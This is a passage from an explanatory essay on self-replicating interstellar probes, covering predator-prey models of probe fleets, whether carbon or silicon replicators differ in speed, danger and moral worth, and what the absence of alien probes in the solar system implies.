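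For example, suppose that one seed in ten survives, and that a colony can launch 10 seeds after 50 years or 1,000 after 500. Waiting gives the colony 100 potential successors instead of 1. But with 5-light-year hops at 0.1c, a lineage that launches early spreads 5.5 times as fast as one that waits, so the next oases are already taken when the slower lineage's seeds arrive.

Tougher seeds also have a large advantage at the edge. If seeds face a constant risk per light year and only one in a trillion survives the trip, halving that risk raises survival to one in a million, so a million tougher seeds would yield as many survivors on average as a trillion plain ones.

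Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Colonists take whatever supports fast growth and move on. They leave behind most of the starlight, gas and other resources that would take too long to exploit, and they never colonise some oases. The winners at this frontier would therefore not consume the whole galaxy, contrary to what Sagan and Newman feared.

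Whether a runaway lineage would overrun the others depends on what happens to the colonists who fall behind. Hanson assumes that they keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry after the front. But few systems far behind the front are still vacant, so speed gains little there, and a lineage that stayed to exploit what was left would have little competition. Hanson says that perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis is that it omits slower waves of colonists with different preferences. He calculates that a second wave from the same origin, moving at well under 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, would have covered less than half the first wave's volume. But once the first wave has reached the edge of the galaxy, the slower one has time to catch up.

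Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested in March 1998 that competing regions would concentrate their resources on their borders and leave their interiors relatively untouched. In his reply, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay that way for long.

Hanson's seeds fly much further than the distance between neighbouring oases, so latecomers, unlike probes limited to short hops, can pass over occupied systems. Very long flights would also weaken his argument, because selection needs many generations. *Space races*, an analysis from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, points out that settling the universe in a few long jumps might favour different strategies. This matters less within the galaxy, because even Barlow's probes, with their 100-light-year hops, would go through 1,000 generations crossing it.

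The argument would face a bigger problem if all the probes carried identical, well-protected instructions, because the colonies would no longer differ. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, accepts that colonists' behaviour depends on how strongly they coordinate. A fleet that faithfully copies one set of instructions is coordinated from the start.

### Probes that eat probes

Other writers expected the probes to hold one another back. In the exchange of letters that Preuss and Bolin opened in 1982, the Nadjs argued that some machines would eventually cannibalise others, because a finished machine is a richer and more convenient source of material than rock. To prevent this, each probe would have to recognise its own kind and leave it alone. The Nadjs thought the only real question was how long this safeguard would take to fail. They concluded that the absence of such machines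 here does not show that nobody has built any.

A probe would benefit from consuming other probes, because they already contain refined metal, motors and chips that a factory like Freitas's could otherwise get only by mining and refining huge amounts of rock.

In *Astrobiology*, a 2005 review of the search for life in the universe, Chyba and Hand used a similar idea to argue that self-reproducing probes would explore the galaxy much more slowly than Tipler claimed. In Wiley's summary of the argument, mutants give up exploring to hunt the other probes. A food web might develop, with probes eating one another in some corner of the galaxy. Bjørk agreed that this would drastically reduce the rate of exploration. According to Wiley, this is one of the main reasons Bjørk, and later Cotta and Morales, simulated probes that can't reproduce.

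### Could the predators catch up?

Wiley replies that predators on Earth can limit their prey because they can catch it. Animals stop to eat and sleep, don't always move at full speed, and don't spend their lives fleeing outwards from a single point. Probes at the front leave each star at full speed, mostly heading away from home, and catching one between stars would be very hard. Both prey and predators stop to copy themselves, so a predator that starts behind the front and stays as long at each star never gets any closer.

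Predators could still keep the fleet out of part of the galaxy. If they arise to the east of the home star and cut off the probes there, the fleet may never visit the systems beyond, a region Wiley calls a "predator shadow". Probes heading west would still reach the far edge.

Predators could confine the fleet completely only if they arose independently in enough places to surround it, which would take many very particular mutations. Even then, if many civilisations launched probes, their territories might overlap and fill the galaxy.

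But predators may not need to stop for as long as their prey, since taking parts from another probe could save them both digging and time. If captured parts let predators copy themselves in 50 years while their prey need 500, the predators would advance 5.5 times as fast. Occupied systems, which could delay an ordinary variant, would supply them with prey. If predators arose on the eastern front when the fleet had spread 10,000 light years from home, they would reach the western front about 490,000 years later, when that front would be about 14,400 light years from home.

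Wiley considers predators that spend less time copying themselves, but says they couldn't reduce the prey in all directions at once. That is true of a single group chasing the front in one direction, but predators that multiply can spread in every direction. His reply is much stronger for slow probes. At 30 kilometres per second, predators that copy themselves in 50 years would spread less than 1 per cent faster than their prey, so closing a gap of 1,000 light years would take more than a billion years. Even fast predators would have to find and overpower the factories, and Wiley sees no reason to assume that the prey are defenceless.

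### Forgan's model

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, asked what happens when predators and prey share the same star systems. He scattered 500 stars through a ring between about 23,000 and 33,000 light years from the centre of the galaxy and linked them in a network. At each star he applied the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use to describe predators and prey. With R thousand prey, P thousand predators and time in millions of years, the equations are, in slightly simplified notation:

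rate of change of R = bR(1 − R/K) − aRP + arrivals − departures

rate of change of P = cRP − mP + arrivals − departures

The prey multiply at a rate b, which slows as their number approaches K, the most the system can support. Predators destroy prey at a rate that depends on how often the two meet, which is why R and P are multiplied together. These meetings also produce new predators at a rate set by c, and predators die at a rate m. More probes travel between stars when the stars are close together and the probes are fast.

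In the main run, b was 0.6, a was 1.33, c and m were both 1, and K was 20. Forgan put 1,800 prey and 1,000 predators at one star and left the rest empty. He then changed the flow of probes between stars, or let one quantity vary at random from star to star:

| What Forgan changed | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (main run) | Outflow 10⁻³ | Numbers rise and fall about every 9 million years, then settle |
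| Outflow, at every star | 10⁻⁹ | Similar totals, but settling takes 200 to 400 million years |
| Prey birth rate, b | 0.5 to 2.0 | Totals keep rising and falling, about every 9 million years |
| Prey limit, K | 5 to 30 | Smaller swings, with no clear period |
| Outflow, star by star | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Local cycles differ, but the overall totals of predators and prey share the same period |

Many prey survived, and Forgan concluded that predation doesn't explain why we see no probes. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) cites this result to dismiss the related idea that some civilisations build probes to hunt other probes.

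Predation removes about 93 per cent of the probes, but more than 1,400 remain in every system. When the numbers settle, the second equation gives R = m/c. With the values in the main run, that is 1,000 prey at each star, alongside about 430 predators, compared with 20,000 prey if there were no predators.

The prey were also so likely to survive because the ratio m/c doesn't contain b, K or the outflow, the quantities Forgan varied. If the predators were 1,000 times better at turning prey into new predators, the populations would balance at one prey probe per star. With even better predators, real prey could die out because probes come in whole numbers, whereas a population in the equations can fall to a millionth of a probe and still recover.

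Other assumptions also help the prey. One is that raw material never runs out, although Forgan expects a typical system's supply to last too long for this to matter. A more important one is that predators depend entirely on prey, so when prey become scarce, the predators die off and the prey recover. A mutant that kept its ancestors' mining equipment could live on rock while it hunted down the last prey.

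Some of the simplifications put the prey at a disadvantage. Forgan's predators never eat one another, and he notes that if they did, prey might become more numerous. The predators are also present from the beginning, so the prey don't get the head start that Wiley describes.

### Losses without predators

Peacock (2018), in *Fermi and Lotka*, proposes a limit on the spread of probes that needs no predators. It is based on a 1926 finding by Alfred Lotka, who also gave his name to the equations Forgan used. Lotka found that the share of scientists who publish n papers falls roughly as 1/n². About 60 per cent publish one paper, 15 per cent publish two and 0.6 per cent publish ten.

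The philosopher Peacock suggests that survival follows a similar law, because a species either survives a threat or doesn't, just as a journal either publishes a paper or doesn't. Few species would then survive enough threats to be noticeable from other stars. He thinks the same probably applies to probes, which could in principle multiply exponentially but would face a long series of dangers. He says the idea needs more study and acknowledges that some probes might still spread widely.

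There is little basis for applying this law to probes. Peacock acknowledges that nobody has a fully satisfactory explanation of why such laws are so common, and having two possible outcomes isn't enough to produce such a law. If each threat independently kills half of those that face it, about one in 1,000 survives ten threats. This decline is exponential, so it eventually becomes much steeper than Lotka's.

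A decline as gradual as Lotka's wouldn't stop a population that keeps doubling. Suppose the share of lines surviving n generations is 0.6/n², and the number of lines would otherwise double each generation. After 37 generations only 0.04 per cent survive, but that is still about 60 million lines. Hanson's frontier could keep moving even if only one seed in a trillion arrived, as long as each colony launched a trillion. To stop the expansion, losses would have to leave each factory with fewer than one successor on average, or destroy factories everywhere at once, which becomes harder as they spread.

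### What predation could prevent

Predators would do little to stop probes from visiting new systems, because they feed on probes that have already arrived. Systems would remain unvisited only if they lay in a predator shadow, or if the predators were fast enough to catch the front of the probes' expansion.

Predators could have a much larger effect on which probes occupy the galaxy than on whether it is occupied at all. The original fleet might lose system after system, but predators would then occupy those systems, either alone or in a mixture like the one in Forgan's model. The galaxy would end up empty only if the predators lost the ability to mine, ate every last probe and then starved, because a single surviving factory could start the expansion again.

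Predation could do the most to limit how much matter probes consume. A predator that builds itself entirely from captured probes takes no new matter from the star system, and in Forgan's main run predators keep the number of probes far below what each system could support. But if predators can also mine and have lost their limit on copying, they are a runaway lineage too. They could wipe out their prey and still turn the rest of the system into probes.

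## Does it matter whether the replicators are made of silicon or carbon?

Forgan took his predator and prey equations from biology, and they worked for probes without any term for what the probes are made of. This is an example of substrate neutrality, the claim that some property of replicators doesn't depend on their material. But people who treat silicon and carbon as equivalent may mean any of four things:

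- Any substrate can support reproduction that goes on indefinitely.
- Replicators of every substrate would spread through the galaxy about equally fast.
- They would all be equally dangerous.
- A takeover by one kind would be as good or as bad as a takeover by any other.

Replicators made of the same material can differ widely. An oak tree and a cholera bacterium are both made of carbon compounds, but the bacterium spreads much faster and is dangerous to people.

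### Which materials can reproduce?

Von Neumann's logic of self-replication doesn't specify a material, but not every material would work. Some parts of the machine have to store a description of it unchanged, and others have to read the description, copy it and build from it. A cloud of helium can't do any of this. It is still defensible to claim that more than one material could.

Silicon couldn't simply replace the elements in a living cell. Barrow and Tipler (1986), in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*, explain that cells use phosphorus and sulphur compounds to carry energy from one reaction to another. They say silicon is unsuitable for this because it can't form multiple bonds. (Chemists had made a few compounds with double-bonded silicon by then, but only by shielding the bond with bulky groups of atoms.) A silicon probe wouldn't need this chemistry, because "silicon" in this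 debate is shorthand for manufactured machinery, which could use silicon in its chips and solar cells and move energy around as electricity.

There is far more evidence for carbon replicators than for silicon ones. Carbon-based life has been reproducing on Earth for at least 3.5 billion years, while no machine has yet built a complete copy of itself from raw materials. In the exchange of letters that Preuss and Bolin opened, Katz counted the million living species as von Neumann machines as part of an argument against Tipler. He wrote that only one of those species can build rockets, and that a colonising machine would also have to survive a long journey and multiply somewhere hostile. He expected anything like a modern computer to break down. Katz argued that Tipler would have suggested sending people if he had thought them capable of the trip, and he saw no evidence that synthetic machines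 could do better.

Wiley draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Life shows that matter can form self-copying systems, so he finds it absurd to suppose that a civilisation a thousand or more years ahead of ours couldn't imitate it. But life doesn't show that a metal version would be practical, and so far only Katz's side has evidence from experience.

The word "indefinitely" raises another problem. In his 1986 letter to The New York Review of Books, Tipler argued that organic life is doomed in the very distant future, by cold and proton decay if the universe expands forever, or by heat if it collapses. He thought the known laws of physics would allow machine life to continue. So although Tipler insisted that a metal person would still be a person, he thought that what a replicator is made of affects whether it can reproduce forever.

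His reasoning also counts against silicon. Every atomic nucleus contains protons, so their decay would destroy iron and silicon along with carbon. Any surviving machines would have to be made of something other than atoms. Proton decay would not affect a takeover of the galaxy, which would be over long before the protons decayed.

### Would people spread more slowly than machines?

A replicator's material can affect the speed of the expansion front only by changing the distance between stops, the travel speed or the replication time.

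Barrow and Tipler treat colonisation by people as a special case of exploration by universal constructors, because they count a human being as one. In their fastest scenario, probes travel 5 light years at 0.05c and then take 100 years to replicate. Each step takes 200 years, so the probes cross the galaxy in 4 million years.

These figures are a guess, and the evidence about replication time comes from human examples. Humans reproduce in 20 to 30 years. The United States took about 300 years to become an industrial nation, mostly because people had to work out which machines to build. Germany and Japan already knew which machines to build, and they rebuilt their industries within a decade of the Second World War. O'Neill estimated that a space colony could produce more colonies in less than a century.

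All these examples involve carbon-based replicators, so they can't show that machines would replicate as quickly. Germany and Japan also had many skilled workers left and could import what they lacked. Freitas, who worked from a list of the machinery a probe would need, got a replication time of a thousand years.

Eric Jones and Barham Smith, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, thought people would colonise the galaxy themselves. In their letter in the Preuss and Bolin exchange, they called colonisation by von Neumann machines "very silly", and asked why a product of Darwinian evolution would give the galaxy to machines when the same technology could carry human genes. Their earlier Monte Carlo simulations, which modelled human migration between the stars many times with random variations, suggested that our descendants would fill the galaxy in no more than 100 million years.

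That is well within Tipler's range of 4 million to 300 million years for machines. The front has to average only 0.001c to cross 100,000 light years in 100 million years, so settlers travelling at 0.1c in 5-light-year hops could spend almost 5,000 years at each star before sending anyone onward. Katz guesses that a self-sustaining colony needs at least 100,000 people, which a colony of 100 growing by 2 per cent a year would reach in about 350 years.

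Newman and Sagan also based a model of galactic colonisation on data about how animals and people have spread. Barrow and Tipler report that in this model colonising the galaxy takes about 100 million years, within a factor of three of their own upper figure for machines. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because Newman and Sagan assumed faster ships but much slower settlement. Their colonists fill each system before moving on, which biologists call a K-strategy. Barrow and Tipler's probes follow an r-strategy, reproducing as quickly as they can while there is empty space ahead. Both strategies are common among living things, and machines could follow either.

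Even so, a replicator's material does affect its abilities:

| | Human colony | Bacteria | Probe like Freitas's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time in good conditions | 35 years, at 2% growth a year | 20 minutes | About 50 years for the seed |
| Radiation dose | About 4 gray kills half of people | The hardiest species survive 5,000 gray | Hardened chips tolerate about 1,000 to 10,000 gray |
| Smallest self-sufficient unit | 100 to 100,000 people, by the guesses in Katz's letter | One cell, about a trillionth of a gram | A 443-tonne seed |
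| Can it build a starship? | Perhaps | No | Yes, by design |

The hardiest bacteria survive about as much radiation as hardened chips do, and over a thousand times as much as people, so radiation tolerance differs far more between people and bacteria than between carbon and silicon. On the way to Mars, the Curiosity rover measured about 0.17 gray (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year. At that rate, a crew would absorb about 8.5 gray on a 50-year trip. Spread over that time, the dose would cause cancers but wouldn't kill them outright. A 50,000-year trip would deliver about 8,500 gray, which would destroy most things without heavy shielding or continual repair.

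Freezing wouldn't solve the problem, because frozen cells can't repair themselves. Barrow and Tipler noted that nobody had shown that frozen cells would survive such a journey, whereas a computer's memory could be made stable. They proposed sending the instructions for a human being as data stored in silicon. On arrival, the probe would build a space colony, synthesise a fertilised egg and grow it in an artificial womb, and robots would bring up the child.

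The human genome holds about 6 billion bits, roughly a 1,500th of the information Freitas estimated for his probe, so storing it would be easy. Barrow and Tipler claim that the genes of one cell contain all the information needed to make a person, but this is more doubtful. An egg also contains membranes, ribosomes and other machinery from the mother, and the probe would have to build these too.

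Needing the right kind of planet can also slow or stop an expansion. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues' formula implies that probes that can use every star system need a range of about 7.3 light years to keep spreading if the stars are treated as fixed, while settlers who could use only one system in 100 would need about 34 light years. People who could live in space colonies built from asteroids would avoid this problem. Barrow and Tipler saw no physical barrier to *Homo sapiens* or its descendants spreading through much of the visible universe.

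The distinction would disappear if people became software. Centauri Dreams' *Dreaming of von Neumann* (2008) describes a probe that carries uploaded minds (human minds copied into a computer) and builds more computers for them at its destination. Probes could also build receivers, so that other uploaded people could follow by radio at the speed of light. This wouldn't speed up the front, because a probe has to build each receiver first. But Wiley points out that a fully computerised civilisation could explore and colonise in the same ships, and could start building the next ships as soon as the first arrived, without waiting for the colony to grow.

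### Probes that are partly or wholly alive

The simplest carbon-based version of a probe is Crick and Orgel's directed panspermia, in which a civilisation deliberately sends microbes to other planets. In his article, Ornstein called it a revival of the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius's old idea that life spreads naturally between worlds.

Bacteria would multiply faster than any factory. With unlimited food, one cell dividing every 20 minutes would produce 1,000 tonnes of bacteria in about a day. But bacteria cannot travel to the next star by themselves. On Earth, the first rockets came about 4 billion years after the first cells. If every 5-light-year hop took that long, crossing the galaxy would take 80 trillion years. The sender would therefore have to build every spacecraft itself, as with Bjørk's probes, and the number of planets with life would grow only as fast as the sender could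 launch spacecraft.

In March 2026 the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb suggested a cheaper way to send microbes, by attaching a capsule of them to an interstellar object like the comet 3I/ATLAS, which passed through the solar system in 2025. But such an object isn't heading for any particular star. At the density of stars near the Sun, it would travel roughly 20 billion light years, on average, before passing as close to a star as Jupiter is to the Sun. The capsule would therefore need to steer itself, which would make the comet unnecessary.

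Freeman Dyson combined life and machinery in a single design. Freitas and Merkle describe a 1970 lecture in which Dyson's imagined replicators were still machines, including one meant to supply Mars with water from the ice of Saturn's moon Enceladus. But in his 1979 book *Disturbing the Universe*, he proposed a one-kilogram spacecraft, which he later called Astrochicken, that was part living tissue, part microelectronics and part artificial intelligence.

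Astrochicken would leave Earth on an ordinary rocket, hatch and grow a solar collector to power an ion engine, which produces thrust by expelling charged particles. It would feed on material from the moons and rings of the outer planets and radio its findings home. The Debrief's *What Came First*, an earlier essay by Loeb, adds that it would lay eggs that hatch into more Astrochickens.

Such a design is attractive because it could be small. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram and makes nearly all its own parts, while Freitas needed a 443-tonne seed. If living tissue could grow most of a probe from ice and carbon compounds, the probe would be far cheaper to launch. But unless Astrochicken could also grow its own chips, it would stop reproducing when its supply ran out, as Borgue and Hein's probe would. Dyson also designed it for the solar system, and a craft that depends on sunlight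 would need another source of power between the stars.

Xenobots are the closest anyone has come to building a living machine that reproduces. They are small clusters of frog embryo cells that swim by beating tiny hairs. In 2021 their makers put some in a dish with thousands of loose frog cells. The xenobots swept the loose cells into piles, and the larger piles developed into new swimming clusters that could do the same. The process stopped after a few generations, even when the xenobots had shapes that a computer had chosen to improve it.

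The Debrief essay calls xenobots the first self-replicating living robots, but they copied only an arrangement of cells. They didn't make the cells or the DNA inside them. The loose cells formed swimming clusters because frog cells can do that by themselves. Like von Neumann's machine in its reservoir, xenobots depended on finished parts, but they passed on no description of their own bodies that would let their copies inherit a new design.

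IBTimes UK's *Humans May Be 'Autonomous Probes' Created by Aliens, Avi Loeb Claims* reports that Loeb has also suggested the best von Neumann probes would be biological. He points out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, while AI data centres use gigawatts. An advanced civilisation might therefore use synthetic biology to build "astronauts" that feed on what they find on a planet and heal their own injuries.

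The energy comparison is misleading. A data centre serves huge numbers of people at once, and thinking would account for very little of a probe's energy use. Freitas's factory runs on 5,000 megawatts, mostly to mine, refine and build, so replacing a one-megawatt computer with a brain would save about 0.02 per cent. Self-repair is a better argument for biology, at least on a planet with suitable food. But The Space Review favours machines for the journey, because bodies are fragile and people already send machines wherever it is too dangerous to go themselves. An essay in Scientific American also suggests that technological relics could outlast biological creatures. Loeb himself seems to see a use for both, since *Opinion Essays by Avi Loeb* lists an April 2026 article titled "Lets Send AI Astronauts, Not Humans, to the Moon".

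He also raises the possibility that humans are themselves probes that somebody built, though he doesn't claim that we are. There is no evidence for it. We share our genetic code and a long line of ancestors with the rest of life on Earth, so any builders would probably have had to start with microbes billions of years ago, which would be a form of directed panspermia.

### Would people be safer than machines?

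Wiley says "biological bias", the assumption that machines can't match living minds, often goes unnoticed. People may accept intelligent machines for the sake of argument, then make criticisms that apply only to stupid ones. He proposes that if we can't imagine brilliant and wise humans multiplying like a cancer as they explored the galaxy, we shouldn't expect probes to do so either.

The charge of bias is partly fair, since a probe able to redesign a factory for an unfamiliar asteroid wouldn't be a simple machine. But calling the humans "wise" assumes that they would stay wise. Sagan and Newman feared that the probes would stop behaving wisely, and people might too. Polynesian settlers reached New Zealand in about 1300, and within two centuries they had hunted the moa, giant flightless birds, to extinction. The settlers were as intelligent as people today and presumably never decided to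 wipe out their own food supply.

People do sometimes stop expanding. In September 1988 *Physics Today* published another round of letters about Tipler, which Field opened in *SETI*. One correspondent took the anthropologist Ben Finney's work on the Polynesians to show that moral objections or social mechanisms could prevent interstellar travel. Tipler replied that the Polynesians had lost interest only after ecological limits, technical limits and people already living in their path made it difficult to go on. He argued that space travellers would face none of these barriers.

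Tipler's later view was more extreme. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), he expects intelligent life to spread like "a horde of locusts", taking apart planets and even stars. He includes all our descendants, whether silicon machines or "the more familiar DNA devices", and argues that any ultimate limit on the matter they could use would condemn them to extinction. On that view, people would fail Wiley's test as badly as machines.

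Tipler also argues that the fear of losing control of our probes applies equally to our biological descendants, because no species stays the same forever. In one respect, it applies more strongly to our descendants. Each human child is born with about 70 new mutations, and human settlers whose front moved at 0.009c would take 11 million years to cross the galaxy, longer than the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The settlers who reached the far side would almost certainly be a different species, while probes with well-protected instructions could arrive unchanged.

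Whether that makes machines safer depends on their goals. Their makers could give every probe a firm limit on copying and preserve that limit for millions of years, which nobody could do with a human population, but they could also preserve a mistake in the probes' goals for just as long.

Machines might also want things that no person would. Humans share a long evolutionary history, and nearly all feel hunger, pain, affection for their children and a need for company. These feelings often cause conflict, but they also make people fairly predictable to one another. A probe might have none of them. It could be brilliant and care only about mapping every rock in the galaxy. Wiley's test compares the intelligence of people and probes, but intelligence doesn't determine what either wants.

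People also limit their own growth in a way that machines might not. In more than half the world's countries, women now have too few children to replace the population, although nobody designed humans to stop multiplying. In a colonised galaxy, groups that kept having large families could eventually outnumber the rest, as in Hanson's model, but they could still choose to stop, unlike a factory whose only instruction is to keep building.

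Machines would be easier to redesign than living things. Barrow and Tipler argue that a von Neumann probe can't become obsolete, because its makers can radio it plans for newer devices. They estimate that natural selection needs about (1/S) ln I generations to completely change a genome of I bits, where S measures the strength of selection. For a genome of 10 billion bits and an S of 1 per cent, that is 2,300 generations, or nearly 60,000 years for people. Genetic engineering could be much faster, but it would still have to be done one generation at a time or repeated in billions of living bodies.

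This flexibility would let makers correct a mistake, but it could also let one forged or badly written message change an entire fleet. Someone who sends a message to a human colony can only try to persuade the people there.

A replicator's material also affects what it consumes. A metal probe would probably mine asteroids and small moons rather than the Earth, where strong gravity means that launching anything takes more energy. Bacteria would be harmless on a dry asteroid but might overrun a living planet. The Debrief essay raises the possibility of "parasitic replicators" that use inhabited planets to copy themselves, as a virus uses a cell.

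Knowing that a replicator is carbon-based tells us little about how dangerous it would be, because replicators made of the same elements can pose different dangers. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. They would contain the same kinds of atoms as other bacteria, but immune systems might fail to recognise them and predators might not be able to digest them.

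### Would it matter who took over?

Tipler argued in his letter to The New York Review of Books that material makes no moral difference. He compared restricting a metal person's reproduction to restricting a black person's because of skin colour. The Christian Science Monitor's *Is the universe an accident?*, a 1986 review of Barrow and Tipler's book, quotes their conclusion that machines may be our "ultimate heirs" and could carry on our civilisation and values after our species is gone. The reviewer asked exactly what they meant by the values we care about.

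The question matters because our heirs could carry on very different things. Jones and Smith wanted human genes to reach the stars. Tipler cared more about minds and ideas. He described radio contact, in the 1988 letters that Field opened, as colonisation by memes, or complexes of ideas, and argued that anyone with moral objections to colonisation by genes should object to radio contact too. The two differ in an important way, because people can reject an idea they hear by radio but can't ignore a factory that is dismantling their moon. The letters contain no debate about whether a replicator's material matters. Their only remark about carbon comes from Thomas McDonough of the Planetary Society, who wrote that carbon compounds had become complex enough for intelligence on Earth and might have done so elsewhere.

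Whether a takeover is good or bad surely depends more on what the replicators experience and value than on what they are made of. If bacteria feel nothing and they spread to every habitable planet, the galaxy would be full of carbon-based life that had no good experiences. A galaxy of uploaded people leading happy lives would seem much better, even if they all ran on silicon. Factories that felt nothing and built only more factories would be no better than the bacteria, and much worse if they had destroyed inhabited worlds to do it. The worst outcome might be enormous numbers of probes that could suffer, made by a process that didn't depend on their welfare.

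Material could still matter indirectly, because it may affect whether a system has experiences. Some philosophers think that any system organised in the right way would have them, whatever it was made of. Others think that experience depends on particular features of living brains, and that a computer could behave exactly like a person without feeling anything. Barrow and Tipler avoid the disagreement by taking "the behavioral point of view", on which a machine that behaves like a person counts as one. This rule is reasonable for deciding how to treat a machine that might be a person. But if the second group of philosophers is right, handing the galaxy to such machines would leave it empty of experience, and nobody could tell from their behaviour.

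Conscious probes might care about nothing that people care about, and probes might faithfully protect human beings and their work without being conscious. Human descendants might not keep our values either, especially after 11 million years of evolution. Choosing settlers with human genes, as Jones and Smith prefer, therefore wouldn't ensure that they cared about the same things as the people who sent them.

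Even if intelligent machines are persons, Tipler's conclusion about their reproduction doesn't follow, because being a person doesn't give anyone the right to use other people's homes as material for offspring. If it would be right to stop human settlers from dismantling an inhabited star system, it would be right to stop machine persons too. Tipler's comparison with racism counts against restricting machines because they are metal, but not against limiting how much of the galaxy any replicator may take.

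## What does the absence of alien probes tell us about the risk?

Nobody can safely test whether self-reproducing probes would run out of control. But if other civilisations arose in the galaxy long before ours, some may already have launched probes. We have found none in the solar system, and people have drawn very different conclusions from that.

### The Hart–Tipler argument

The Hart–Tipler argument concludes from this absence that no other technological civilisation has arisen in the galaxy. Its premises are:

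1. If other technological civilisations had arisen, at least one would have sent out colonists or self-reproducing probes.
2. Those colonists or probes would have reached the solar system by now.
3. If they had reached it, we would see them or their effects.
4. We see neither.

Strictly, the conclusion covers only civilisations old enough for their probes to have got here.

The second premise has the best support, because even slowly spreading probes would cross the galaxy in a fraction of its age. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) calculate that a craft travelling at 0.1c could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed. But they call the argument flawed, because we have barely begun to search systematically for probes or traces of past visits.

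Tipler treats the absence of alien probes as undeniable, and compares it to the darkness of the night sky, from which astronomers can infer a great deal about the universe. But the absence of probes is much harder to confirm than the darkness of the sky, because a ten-metre probe on an asteroid could easily escape notice. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) points out that arguing from the absence of visitors is invalid if we can't say whether we would probably have observed them.

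Suppose you thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a probe had come here. If you had a 99 per cent chance of noticing such a probe, seeing nothing should lower your estimate to about 1 per cent. If you had a 1 per cent chance of noticing it, your estimate should fall only to 49.7 per cent.

The strength of the argument therefore depends on what the probes do. If they had consumed the solar system, we couldn't have missed it. They also seem unlikely to have occupied it, since our spacecraft have visited every planet without meeting resistance. But probes that only visited could still be here undetected.

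### How many probes should be here?

Wiley estimated the number of probes in the solar system by multiplying four factors:

N_r = N_s × f_r × n_r × G_r

| Factor | Meaning | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| N_s | Societies that have ever arisen, including colonies | 100,000 | 10 billion |
| f_r | Share of societies that launch probes | 0.1 | 1 |
| n_r | Missions launched by each of those societies | 1 | 10 |
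| G_r | Share of the galaxy that each mission reaches | 0.01 | 1 |
| N_r | Probes in the solar system | 100 | 100 billion |

Each mission sends one probe to each star it reaches. Wiley called the result absurd and took it as a measure of how serious the Fermi paradox is. But a hundred billion probes of 1,000 tonnes each would together weigh only about as much as one asteroid 45 kilometres across, and a hundred probes would be very easy to miss.

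Most of the range comes from N_s, which Wiley based on other people's guesses. Published estimates of the number of civilisations that have ever arisen run from 300 to 10 billion, with few below 10,000, and he added a factor of ten for colonies. None of these numbers comes from observing a civilisation. With his low values for the other factors, the expected number of probes here falls below one if there have been fewer than 1,000 societies. He also assumes that every probe that ever arrived is still here, although many would have broken up or left.

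Wiley's calculation therefore shows that if civilisations are as common as many people have guessed, either they launch far fewer successful probes than he assumed or we have overlooked some. It can't show that civilisations are common.

### How much of the solar system have we searched?

Lazio (2026), in *Technosignatures in the Solar System*, tried to rule out the presence of alien technology and concluded that he couldn't. His survey of the best available images shows why:

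| Body | Smallest detail in the best images |
|---|---|
| Moon | 0.5 metres over part of the surface, 100 metres everywhere |
| Mars | 1 metre over about 1% of the surface, 100 metres everywhere |
| Mercury | 250 metres |
| Venus | 120 to 300 metres |
| Ceres, the largest asteroid | 500 metres |
| Jupiter's moons Ganymede and Europa | About 10 metres |
| Saturn's moons | Up to about 1 kilometre |
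| Uranus's moons | 10 kilometres or more, over part of their surfaces |
| Neptune's moon Triton | 3 kilometres, over a third of the surface |

Spacecraft have never photographed most asteroids and comets. Even a large mine could be hard to recognise. Mining the 60 billion tonnes of ore that Freitas's factory needs for one probe would leave a hole roughly 3 kilometres across. That hole would fill about one pixel in images of Triton and would be invisible in images of Uranus's moons.

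Objects in open space are often easier to detect than to identify. Lazio imagines a fully reflective sail with an area of one square kilometre, about as far from the Sun as Jupiter. Existing telescopes could spot it, but it would look like one more faint object among more than 100,000. Astronomers classified an object called 2020 SO as an asteroid until its unusual orbit prompted a closer look and its spectrum matched a rocket stage from an old Moon mission.

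A working factory should be easier to find, because it gives off heat. Lazio calculates that a 30-metre mining facility at 1,000 kelvin, on an asteroid at 100 kelvin, would change the signal from a pixel one kilometre wide by about 1 per cent. That figure assumes the signal rises in proportion to temperature, which is true only at long wavelengths. The total heat from a surface rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so the facility would radiate about nine times as much as the rest of the pixel. At full power, Freitas's 5,000-megawatt factory would radiate nearly 900 times as much as a square kilometre of the same asteroid. A careful infrared survey could therefore check for active factories much sooner than anyone could photograph every surface.

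Dead machines are harder to find, and they may be very old. Lazio cites an estimate that artefacts on a planet or moon would be difficult to recognise after about a million years, but Henrique, Sheikh and Fields (2026) suggest in *Solar System Surface Technosignatures* that traces on bodies without weather or moving crust could last for hundreds of millions of years. Even so, a probe that landed early in the solar system's history could have eroded beyond recognition.

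Software can already help with the search. Henrique and colleagues describe a program that looked for anomalies in images of the Moon and picked out the Apollo 17 lander without examples to learn from. But they report that nobody has yet used such data to calculate how many artefacts could still be on any surface. Ellery expects we may find evidence of probes by accident when we start mining the Moon and asteroids.

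### From the galaxy to the universe

If probes can also travel between galaxies, the Hart–Tipler argument applies to the whole universe. Kipping tested this with a model that has only three adjustable quantities. The first is the spawn rate, λ, which is the average number of "infections" that start in each galaxy per billion years. The other two are the speed at which infections spread and the earliest time one can start.

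An infection is anything that spreads by itself and stops a galaxy from producing observers like us. Runaway probes would count if they consumed habitable planets, but not if they only explored. Kipping assumes that an infected galaxy stays infected and immediately starts infecting others in every direction.

The expected number of infections that have started in or reached a typical galaxy is kλ, where k depends on the speed, the time available and how close together galaxies are. The chance that none has reached it is e^(−kλ), so the fraction of galaxies filled by infections is

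f = 1 − exp(−kλ)

For the start time, Kipping prefers 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, since that is about how long the Earth took to produce a technological species. The table shows how common infections would then have to be:

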